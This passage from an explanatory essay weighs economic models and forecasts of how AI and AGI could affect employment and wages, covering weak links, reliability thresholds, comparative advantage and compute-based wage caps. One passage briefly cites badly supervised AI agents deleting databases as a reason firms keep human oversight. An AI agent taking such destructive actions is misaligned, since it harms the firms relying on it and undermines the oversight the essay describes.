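The formula also depends on competition. If a firm keeps its price the same and takes the savings as profit, purchases don't rise, and a 50 percent productivity gain cuts its employment by a third. Any new jobs would then have to come from what the owners do with the profit.

### The tasks that machines leave behind

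Most products need many different tasks, and doing one of them perfectly does not make up for doing another badly or not at all. A hospital could have free and instant scheduling, note-taking and scan-reading, and the number of operations would still depend on how many surgeons and nurses it had. Economists call the tasks that limit output weak links, and the work that people still do on them is bottleneck work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that an office computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

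Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, while the amount of all other work stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

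Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinite productivity there would add less than 1 percent to output. The paper's next example is all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which it assumes is half of what labour is paid, or a third of GDP. By the formula, infinite productivity in that work would multiply output by 1.5^0.43, or about 1.19, an increase of about 19 percent (the paper gives 18 percent).

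This result is very sensitive to σ. Output rises by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out any output the displaced office workers would add if they moved into the remaining jobs.

Weak links are good for workers because income goes to whoever does the scarce tasks. Suppose that people permanently keep 5 percent of tasks, perhaps the ones Jones and Tonetti mention, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines did the other 95 percent at no cost, output would rise about 3.6 times. Nearly all income would go to workers, because capital would no longer be scarce.

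Jones and Tonetti's model supports the claim that demand for human work would remain high as long as some essential tasks needed people. It doesn't show directly that people would have jobs, because it assumes that every worker is always employed on some task. Unemployment therefore cannot occur in the model, however fast machines improve. In reality, an accountant who loses a job can't start work as an electrician a month later.

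The model doesn't guarantee a slow transition either. Jones and Tonetti used it to project two scenarios. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across US business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The historical rates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period. A rival model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

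### Work that doesn't exist yet

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects on demand for labour. Demand falls when machines take over some tasks, and it rises when new tasks appear that people do relatively better than machines. The second effect has been strong over the past century. Tawil cites research by David Autor and colleagues, which found that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in lines of work that did not exist in 1940.

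Machines have rarely taken over an entire occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor report that of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, was fully automated. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service.

AI is already creating work for people. Someone has to tell an agent what to do, check what it did and take responsibility if it goes wrong. Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. He has also noticed that as AI does more of the work of building systems in his own field, people spend more of their time evaluating them.

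Autor's figure is less reassuring as an annual rate. New lines of work reached 60 percent of jobs over 78 years, so the share held by the old ones shrank by only about 1.2 percent a year. If AI removed 5 percent of existing jobs a year, new kinds of work would have to appear about four times as fast as they did then. That might happen, since AI could also speed up the founding of new businesses, but the historical record doesn't show new work appearing at that rate.

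The arguments from new tasks and from weak links are also in some tension. If every task is essential, each new one can also hold up production, and Jones and Tonetti note that adding tasks in their model could easily reduce output. They leave new tasks out and count only new ways of doing old ones. So the two arguments can't simply be added together, though both may be right about different parts of the economy.

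### If machines can do everything

AGI, as defined earlier, could do essentially all paid work, including manual work. Most of the case for continued employment depends on some work remaining that it can't do.

Bessen says his model covers technology that makes workers more productive, not technology that replaces them completely, which he considers rare. Once a product needs no human labour, making it cheaper can increase sales a thousandfold without creating a job. New spending from higher incomes has the same problem, because machines can also supply whatever people buy next.

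New tasks won't protect workers if AGI can do those tasks too. Malone and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020. Their optimism about jobs depended on their belief that complete human-level AI was at least many decades away.

The effect on weak links is the largest because automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers eventually receive almost all income if machines can do 95 percent of tasks, but if machines can do 100 percent, all income goes to capital. Workers' share therefore depends heavily on the last few percent of tasks, which are the hardest to forecast. In the slower of the two simulations, the income paths are also almost identical for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from early data which one we were on.

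Slow diffusion is the only mechanism that would still apply if machines could do every task. Even if AGI existed tomorrow, manufacturers would have to build robots, regulators would have to approve them and hospitals would have to learn to use them. In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, Lee (2023) expects it to take many years to make enough humanoid robots to affect the labour market much. But slow diffusion only postpones the problem, and AGI might shorten the delay. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could work out how to rearrange a factory, and it could also run firms that competed with those that were slower to adopt it.

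People might also keep some jobs if AGI were expensive or in short supply. These would be the jobs where using AGI was least worthwhile, and they might pay little.

### How its defenders reply

Narayanan's main reply is that AGI in this sense will not leave the lab ready to work. Much of what professionals know is unwritten, and AI can learn it only through use. A cancer drug that AI came up with in an afternoon would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. So he expects AI that transforms the economy to arrive gradually, through decades of deployment, with no single milestone after which everyone is out of work. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for desk work, where a firm can test an agent on last year's files over a weekend.

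A second reply is that societies can choose to keep humans in charge. Liability law already gives firms a reason to have a person answer for important decisions, and licensing rules reserve some work for qualified professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor want norms and laws to reinforce this even if the technical obstacles disappear. They describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction", which makes it weaker as a forecast. Human oversight costs money, and firms or countries that drop it could undercut those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly supervised agents cause expensive disasters, such as deleted databases, so careless firms will lose out in the market, but this argument holds only while agents remain error-prone.

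Lee relies more on people's preference for human workers. He argues that Starbucks could automate its coffee-making, but that customers are paying partly for a person to make the drink. People pay extra for live concerts and for fitness classes with an instructor in the room. He thinks people will want human judges no matter how well a machine applies the law, and that few parents would leave a two-year-old with a robot.

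These preferences are real and would persist after AGI, since a machine cannot be a human being. But they may not support enough jobs. To keep US unemployment below 10 percent with today's labour force, more than 150 million people would need jobs. If AGI were cheap and widely used, nearly all of those jobs would have to be reserved for people by law or preference. Customers might well spend much more on human company once everything else was cheap, but nobody has shown that they would spend enough to support that many jobs.

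Lee also argues that governments can always prevent a general shortage of jobs. If AI pushes down wages and prices, the central bank can cut interest rates and Congress can cut taxes or spend more, and businesses will hire to meet the extra demand. This works when weak spending causes the unemployment, but it fails under AGI, as the demand argument does, because businesses could meet the extra demand with more machines.

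The more careful advocates concede much of this. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, though he doubts that even this would put people out of work quickly. Hanson expects AI to transform the economy eventually. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asks whether "normal" is the right word for a path that ends, after a few decades, in machines that can replace people in much of what they do.

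In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and others issued a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would behave mostly like a normal technology until "strong" AGI arrived, if it ever did. They also made a testable forecast that, until at least 2029, AI would still get some routine real-world tasks wrong and would be unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability.

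## The view that the forecasts were early, not wrong

Many people who expect AGI to remove most paid work agree that unemployment is low and that most firms have barely changed how they work. But they expect employment to look normal until AI can do whole jobs without supervision, and to change quickly after that. If they are right, the 2019 forecasts were too early but may still be right about the outcome.

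### Who has forecast what

The best-known recent forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years (between May 2026 and May 2030). Even 10 percent would count as mass unemployment if it lasted.

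Amodei also described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant 20 percent of the people who want a job, since about 40 percent of US adults already don't have one.

He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay and explained its range of dates (Fortune, 2026). He expected AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, but allowed extra time because some firms would be slow to adopt it. Fortune reports that his framing has since shifted considerably.

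Other executives have made similar statements that are harder to compare. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That sets a deadline of August 2027, but the forecast is about tasks and could prove right without unemployment rising. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S.", apparently without giving a date (Fortune, 2025). In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil call the automation of all human labour inevitable, though they expect most people to end up much better off.

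Amodei and Suleyman sell AI, and critics have accused Amodei of hyping his product. His proposal to tax AI companies' revenue is some evidence against this, since his own company would pay the tax. Either way, an executive's confidence is weak evidence, and the arguments behind these forecasts matter more.

### Until nobody has to check

The main argument is that AI affects employment very differently before and after it becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised. Andre Infante illustrates this argument in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* with a firm that translates non-fiction books.

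Each book has 5,000 sentences. A translator paid $60 an hour takes 300 hours to translate one, so each translation costs $18,000. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but checking it against the original takes 100 hours even if every sentence is right. Each bad sentence printed costs the firm $50 in lost business. The figures below assume that the checker catches every error and that redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch.

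| Sentences the machine gets right | Translator alone | Machine and checker | Machine alone | Human hours in the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $18,000 | $24,000 | $250,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |

The firm saves 141 hours of work per book as accuracy rises from 50 to 97 percent, and the remaining 109 hours when it reaches 98 percent.

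While the firm still needs checkers, the number of translators it employs depends on demand. Cheaper translation may bring in authors who could not afford it before, and if enough of them come, the firm will hire, as Bessen's cotton mills did. After the machine reaches 98 percent, extra demand creates no work for translators. Infante therefore thinks employment could rise during the early years of automation and then collapse. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has not replaced software engineers, but they are describing a stage that will end.

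Infante's real-world example is the robotaxi. In 2010, Waymo had cars that could drive demonstration routes by themselves. For years afterwards the technology could only assist a driver, because someone alert had to sit in the car in case it made a mistake. Fewer mistakes made the ride more pleasant but saved no labour, since even a car that needed help only once a month had to have a driver in it the whole time. About fifteen years after those first drives, the error rate was low enough for Waymo to remove the driver and run a fleet around the clock with very little labour.

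The example also shows how long the last stage can take. Infante notes that each cut in the error rate costs more than the one before. The translation firm's threshold depends on the $50 penalty, which Infante admits is arbitrary. If the penalty were $500 a sentence, the firm would keep its checkers until the machine got about 99.8 percent of sentences right. Mistakes in a contract or a prescription cost far more than that, so different occupations would reach their thresholds at different times. A sudden collapse in one occupation could be part of a gradual change across the economy, unless AI went from fairly reliable to extremely reliable within a few years.

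The evidence on that is mixed. Narayanan's team found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. But *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, an essay that builds on METR's data, points out that models succeed almost every time on tasks below a certain length, and suggests that this length doubles about as fast as METR's 50 percent time horizon. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with a clear test of success. Much office work is messier, and the essay only guesses that messiness shortens the horizon by a constant factor.

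The threshold argument explains why low unemployment today is less reassuring than it seems. It also makes the view hard to refute, because steady employment fits the argument however long it lasts. A better test would be an occupation in which AI had worked unsupervised for several years. If employers still had as many people doing the same work in that occupation, the argument would be wrong.

### Workers that can be copied

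Narayanan expects delay because firms must reorganise around a new technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected AI to make much of that reorganisation unnecessary. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by about 2027 there would be something like a "drop-in remote worker", able to do basically any job a person could do remotely.

A drop-in worker would join a firm as a new employee does, getting an email account, reading the files, asking colleagues questions and taking on projects. A factory owner in 1900 had to work out how to use electric motors, but firms already know how to use a competent new hire. Highly skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them, and people who hold this view see no reason why AGI should take longer.

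The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling the appeal to slow diffusion "cope" for what the models of the time could not do. If he is right, the models' modest effect on the economy was evidence that they were not good enough, and we can infer little from it about how fast a better model would spread. That seems too strong, since firms also differ greatly in how much they get out of the same model. But his argument does undermine predictions about how fast AGI would be adopted that are based on today's slow adoption.

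The other reason to expect rapid change is that AIs could copy what they learn to one another. Every human accountant has to learn tax law separately, which takes years. Patel imagines billions of AIs that can copy and merge everything they learn, so one copy's experience at one firm would be available to all of them.

Copying a model is nearly free, but running it takes chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the best models. If those agents ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. About 165 million people have jobs in the United States, so by this rough measure the chips could do a lot of office work, though they serve the whole world and have other uses. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given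 level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the annual cost of running an AI would fall in one year from $130,000, which is more than many office workers earn, to $10,000.

None of this applies to manual work. Replacing manual workers would require robots, which factories have to build one at a time.

### A model of the road to AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to pay as machines become able to do more tasks, up to all of them. They divide work into much smaller tasks than O\*NET does. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and so on.

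Dividing work this finely lets them answer the argument that the economy will keep inventing new jobs. They say innovation only recombines basic tasks that people could already do. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do all the basic tasks could do any new job as soon as it appeared.

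Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of compute a machine needs. This is not the same as difficulty for a person. Walking over rough ground is easy for us but takes a lot of compute, while arithmetic takes almost none. A threshold *I* marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it rises over time. If *k* is the capital (machines, including computers) and *l* the labour used on a task, the amount of the task that gets done is:

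- *k* + *l* for tasks below *I*, where people and machines are interchangeable
- *l* for tasks above *I*, where only people can do the work

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so every task is essential to output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and a σ of 0.2. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what happens as the threshold rises while capital and labour stay the same. A wage of 1 is what workers would earn if machines could do nothing.

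| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 86% | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% and above | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation is very good for workers. The tasks that people still do limit how much the economy produces, so moving more people onto them increases output, and workers receive nearly all of the gain.

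But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks. At 50 percent automation there are 2 units of labour for each remaining task, and at 90 percent there are 10, almost as much as the capital on each automated task. Human work is then only slightly scarcer than machine work, so it earns only slightly more. At 91 percent the two are equally abundant, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns, because any further worker would have to do something a machine can also do. By then workers have lost 85 percent of their peak pay, although machines still can't do 9 percent of tasks.

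This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti, in whose model workers kept nearly all income with 95 percent of tasks automated. The difference is the supply of machines. Jones and Tonetti assumed that machines could do their share of tasks at no cost, so the human tasks stayed scarce to the end. In Korinek and Suh's model, the share of tasks at which human labour stops being scarce is

(*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

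where *K* is total capital and *L* total labour. With ten units of capital per worker, the share is 91 percent. With a hundred, it is 99 percent.

### The race between automation and capital

In reality the amount of capital changes too. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, which makes the remaining human work scarcer again. Pay therefore depends on whether investment can keep up with automation.

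Suppose first that task complexity has no upper limit, so some tasks always remain for people but their share keeps shrinking. Korinek and Suh show that wages grow in the long run only if that share shrinks more slowly than a fully automated economy could add capital. With the numbers they use in their simulations, the limit is 18 percent a year, which means the share must take more than about four years to halve. If it halves faster, pay falls to the return on capital and stays there, even though some tasks still require people.

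*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* shows how fast the halving might be. Suppose that the share of tasks in a job that take a person longer than some time *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. Then each time AI's time horizon doubles, the share left to people halves. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI would go from doing half of the tasks to doing 97 percent in two years. That is nearly eight times as fast as the limit in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The essay calls its assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores adoption. It also notes that automation has advanced by only a few percent of tasks a year over the past 80 years.

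If the complexity of tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it. After that, no amount of saving protects wages, because human labor is no longer scarce in any task.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In each, machines start out doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receive about two-thirds of income.

| Scenario | What happens to the tasks left to people | What happens to wages |
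|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Their share shrinks by 1 percent a year but never reaches zero | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | None left after year 20 | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None left after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst, then a long tail | Machines take over a large share within a few years, but some tasks always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

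In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse to about 64 percent below their starting level. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, and almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. The first years of the 20-year scenario look much like business as usual, so rising pay now would not rule that scenario out.

Korinek and Suh took the dates they assumed in their simulations from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, so the simulations are not evidence about when AGI will arrive. They do support the claim that if machines become able to do everything within a couple of decades, pay could collapse before they reach that point.

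Two additions to the model change the outlook for wages in opposite directions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, there is a limit to how much capital is worth adding, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI also automates research, technology improves faster, and wages can rise quickly even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but have not modelled them together.

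Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is more detailed and gives much milder results for this decade. Its most extreme scenario, which uses Korinek and Suh's work as one of its benchmarks, has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages in that scenario are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations and grow faster in other occupations.

### Is any work too complex for machines?

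The argument for an upper limit is that some human brain or group of brains can do every task people do, and brains have finite computing power. Enough compute and the right software should therefore match them, unless brains do something that no machine could. Many people wrongly expected creative work to be an exception.

This argument is persuasive about what is eventually possible, but it gives no date. It also treats compute as the only obstacle. A surgeon's skill depends partly on feedback from thousands of operations, and a negotiator's skill depends partly on knowing the people in the room. More chips can't supply that knowledge, although an AI might collect it if people let it do the work.

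A single threshold is also a poor description of current AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below *I*. Infante distinguishes an AI model's ceiling, the hardest task it sometimes manages, from its floor, the easiest task it sometimes fails. He argues that AI models have high ceilings and low floors. A high ceiling can produce impressive new proofs, but the floor matters more to a firm deciding whether to dismiss its checkers. Judging *I* by AI's best results in mathematics therefore overstates how far it has risen in Korinek and Suh's sense.

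Amodei replies that the weaknesses don't last. In his January essay he recalled that people once thought image models would always draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and he wrote that developers usually fix such flaws within months. That fairly describes many flaws, but robots still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop worker, four years after the date AI researchers had forecast.

Over the next ten or twenty years, the speed of automation may matter more than whether some tasks can never be automated. If the human share of tasks halves every year, wages collapse even if people keep a few tasks forever. Wages can rise for a long time if that share halves only every thirty years, even if machines will eventually do everything.

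### Jobs that people keep for people

Societies can also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give the examples of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, reserving a task for humans has the same effect as machines being unable to do it, so enough nostalgic jobs can keep wages growing after AGI.

They also simulated a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government does nothing until year 14, then holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A country that did this alone would fall far behind its neighbours.

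By the formula above, nostalgic jobs would be enough if they kept more than 9 percent of tasks for people when there are ten units of capital per worker, but only 1 percent when there are a hundred. A fairly small reserved sector could therefore support good wages in a very rich economy. This result depends on the assumption that every task is essential, in which case spending on human judges and carers would grow as everything else got cheaper. If people could easily do without the human version, that spending might not grow. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo makes a related distinction between bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, which it does not, and expects that any work left to humans would be supplementary.

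The preference for human workers may also weaken. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, keeping human judges would be hard to justify, and that people may one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Amodei accepts that a human touch matters for some tasks but doubts that there are enough such tasks, because "we're talking about finding work for nearly everyone" (quoted in CXM World's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks*).

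### Collapsing pay in a model with no unemployment

Nobody is out of work even in the worst of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, because they assume that the labour market always clears, meaning that wages fall until employers want to hire everyone. Their model predicts very low pay, and it cannot by itself support Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. For that forecast to hold, something must also stop wages from falling far enough to employ everyone, or stop people from taking the jobs on offer.

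The speed of automation alone could cause mass unemployment for a time. If many occupations crossed the threshold within a few years, people would lose their jobs faster than they could retrain, even if other work was available. Korinek and Suh left out the cost and delay of changing jobs, which they list among the next steps for research.

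## The view that people keep working but their pay falls behind

A third view of AI and work holds that the unemployment rate is the wrong thing to watch. People who take this view expect that most of those who want a job will find one even after AGI, but most of them also expect pay to fall far behind what the economy produces. Some expect wages above today's, while others expect wages too low to buy food. Korinek and Suh's model gives the bleak version, in which pay collapses while everybody keeps a job.

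### Why people might keep jobs that AI does better

The economics blogger Noah Smith gives a hopeful version of this view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs.

The argument rests on comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. AI has a similar limit, since a chip working on one problem can't work on another, however many chips the world has. Firms will therefore use chips where they earn the most and leave the remaining work to people.

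The table adapts one of Smith's examples. A rack of chips can do either five medical consultations an hour, worth $200 each, or engineering work worth $2,000 an hour. A doctor can do one consultation an hour and is very bad at engineering.

| | Consultations | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of the chips | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| One hour of the doctor | $200 | $20 |

If the chips do the engineering and the doctor sees patients, they produce $2,200 between them, compared with $1,020 if they swap. So the doctor keeps her job, even though the chips could do it five times as fast.

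The doctor's pay is less secure than her job. Suppose the world builds so many chips that the most valuable engineering gets done, and an hour on the rack now rents for $500. The rack can do five consultations in that hour, so each costs $100 and she can't charge more than that. If the rent falls to $50, she can't charge more than $10. Her comparative advantage is still in medicine at either price. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, comparative advantage implies that some human work will stay valuable, but nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

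Smith replies that the cost of diverting chips to medicine should keep rising without limit, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society will pay more for the best uses of AI. He offers no model to support this. In a model by Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, the price of compute instead settles at a fixed level.

### What a worker is worth in chips

Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, meaning that there is a known way to do every kind of paid work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the world's stock of compute keeps growing. AGI in this sense may not be worth using for everything. For example, restaurants would keep their waiters if replacing one took a whole data centre.

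He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its price rises without limit. He says bottleneck work might include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

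Restrepo explains why AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Trade theory might lead us to expect a split instead, with people producing all the energy, say, and AI all the food. But the number of people is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing, so under that split the economy would have ever more food and the same amount of energy. Eventually a little compute would be worth far more producing energy than food, and firms would move it there.

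In the simplest case, all work is bottleneck work. Suppose an hour of a bookkeeper's work would take 10 units of compute to replicate.

1. A person who does an hour of bookkeeping frees 10 units of compute for other uses.
2. AI already does some of every kind of work, so those 10 units are as useful as any others.
3. We can therefore convert all human work into units of compute and add it to the stock of actual compute.
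4. If doubling every input doubles output, output is proportional to that total.

In symbols,

Y = A(Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is compute, H is all human work measured in compute units, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields.

Workers' pay falls behind because the formula adds their work to compute. Before AGI, more machines usually make each worker more productive, because workers do what the machines can't. In this formula, more compute raises output without raising what a worker adds to it. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replicate her work, however large the economy gets. If she can do several kinds of work, she earns the most from the one that would take the most compute to replicate.

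The labour share is H/(Q + H). If H is 100 units, workers receive 50% of all income when Q is 100, 10% when Q is 900 and 1% when Q is 9,900. Their total pay is the same in all three cases. As compute grows, their share tends to zero.

The same cap applies to pay in jobs that AI leaves entirely to people. If having AI and robots wait tables would cost $30 an hour, waiters must earn less than that, because otherwise restaurants would automate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reported the reassuring side of this argument, but the headline overstates Restrepo's claim. He calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary and will never be worth automating. Even if that proves true, waiters would keep their jobs but their pay would not grow with the economy.

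### How high the cap might be

The cap depends on how much compute a person's work takes, which nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. The figures below are illustrative, based on the assumptions that replicating a person's work takes as many operations as the brain performs and that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

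| Operations per second to replicate the work | Chips needed | Rent per chip per hour | Most the worker can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | $2 | $20 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $1 | $10 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2 | $2,000 |

Estimates for the brain differ by a factor of a hundred, and so do the resulting estimates of the cap on wages, so we can't tell from the model whether the cap is above or below current pay. If the cap starts at $2,000, chip prices would have to halve between six and seven times to bring it down to $20.

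The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute a job requires. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second (a figure from 2023), which matches only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Yet according to an estimate listed by Epoch AI, the chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million AI agents at once. Even allowing for the many chips built since 2023, today's software seems to need far less compute than a brain for the work it can do, which would put the cap on pay for that work much lower.

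In Restrepo's model the cap eventually levels off. The real price of compute falls towards A but no further, because once AI does all the bottleneck work, each extra chip adds as much output as the last.

Wages can even grow without limit if AI also does scientific research, because better technology raises the output of both workers and chips. In Restrepo's formulas, wages then grow at a rate of *g*/β and output at *g*(1 + 1/β), where *g* is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 3, close to the value that Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* takes from earlier research, and compute grows by 30 percent a year. Wages would then grow by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Pay would double about every seven years, while workers' share of income shrank towards zero. These are long-run results, and in Anthropic's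 most extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030.

### Would workers earn less than before AGI?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI. If one percent of them, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced things the old way, they would make one percent of what the old economy made. The AGI economy would lose what they had been producing, which in a competitive market equals their pay. If they could produce more in the zone than they earned outside it, their move would raise total output. That can't happen in Restrepo's model, where competitive markets don't waste work, so their pay outside the zone must be at least what it was before AGI.

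The argument applies only to total wages, so a radiologist could lose three-quarters of her pay as long as other workers gained enough to offset her loss.

The comparison is also generous, because the pre-AGI economy in Restrepo's proof uses no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published commentary on his paper, object that the comparison should start from today's partly automated economy, and they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Korinek and Suh's example in the previous section suggests that both sides could be right. Wages there rose steeply and then fell all the way back, which left workers no worse off than if machines had never done any work, but far poorer than at the peak.

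The argument fails if production also needs land or energy and these are scarce. People in the zone would need fields, electricity and somewhere to live. If AGI firms could earn more from the same land and power, they would outbid the people in the zone, who couldn't recreate the old economy without those resources. Restrepo accepts this but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. Someone who owns no land could still be worse off, because that total can rise while wages fall.

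A shortage of ordinary equipment can also lower wages, as the economist Philip Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Suppose investors can buy either fully automated factories or the vans and tools that human workers use. As automated factories become more profitable, only the most productive vans and tools remain worth buying, so workers have less equipment and produce less. If equipment accounts for a third of the value that human workers produce, Trammell's formula implies that quadrupling the return on automated factories would halve wages.

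Wages rise instead if people's tools improve as fast as the automated factories. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that total pay need not vanish as the share of tasks that require people approaches zero, if better tools or more capital raise the value of the remaining work fast enough.

### Gradual and sudden falls in pay

How wages move from today's level to the cap depends on what limits automation. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. In one, firms know how to automate a task, but compute is scarce, so they wait until it is cheap enough. In the other, compute is plentiful, and firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how.

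A hypothetical bookkeeper earns $40 an hour and has no other skill. If compute is the limit, software can already do her job but costs, say, $200 an hour to run. That cost falls to $40 over several years, and from then on her pay falls with it. If know-how is the limit, no software can do her job until someone works out how to build it. If that software costs $5 an hour to run, the most she can earn drops from $40 to $5 at once. She had earned $40 because only people like her could do work that the economy needed.

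A worker with several skills gets more warning, because AI takes over her tasks one at a time and she can move to the others. Total wages across all workers rise throughout when compute is the limit, but can jump up or down when the limit is know-how.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and think that cost could delay automation for a long time. They cite research on computer vision by Svanberg and others, who estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating their tasks halved every year. They also note that the annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–18. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

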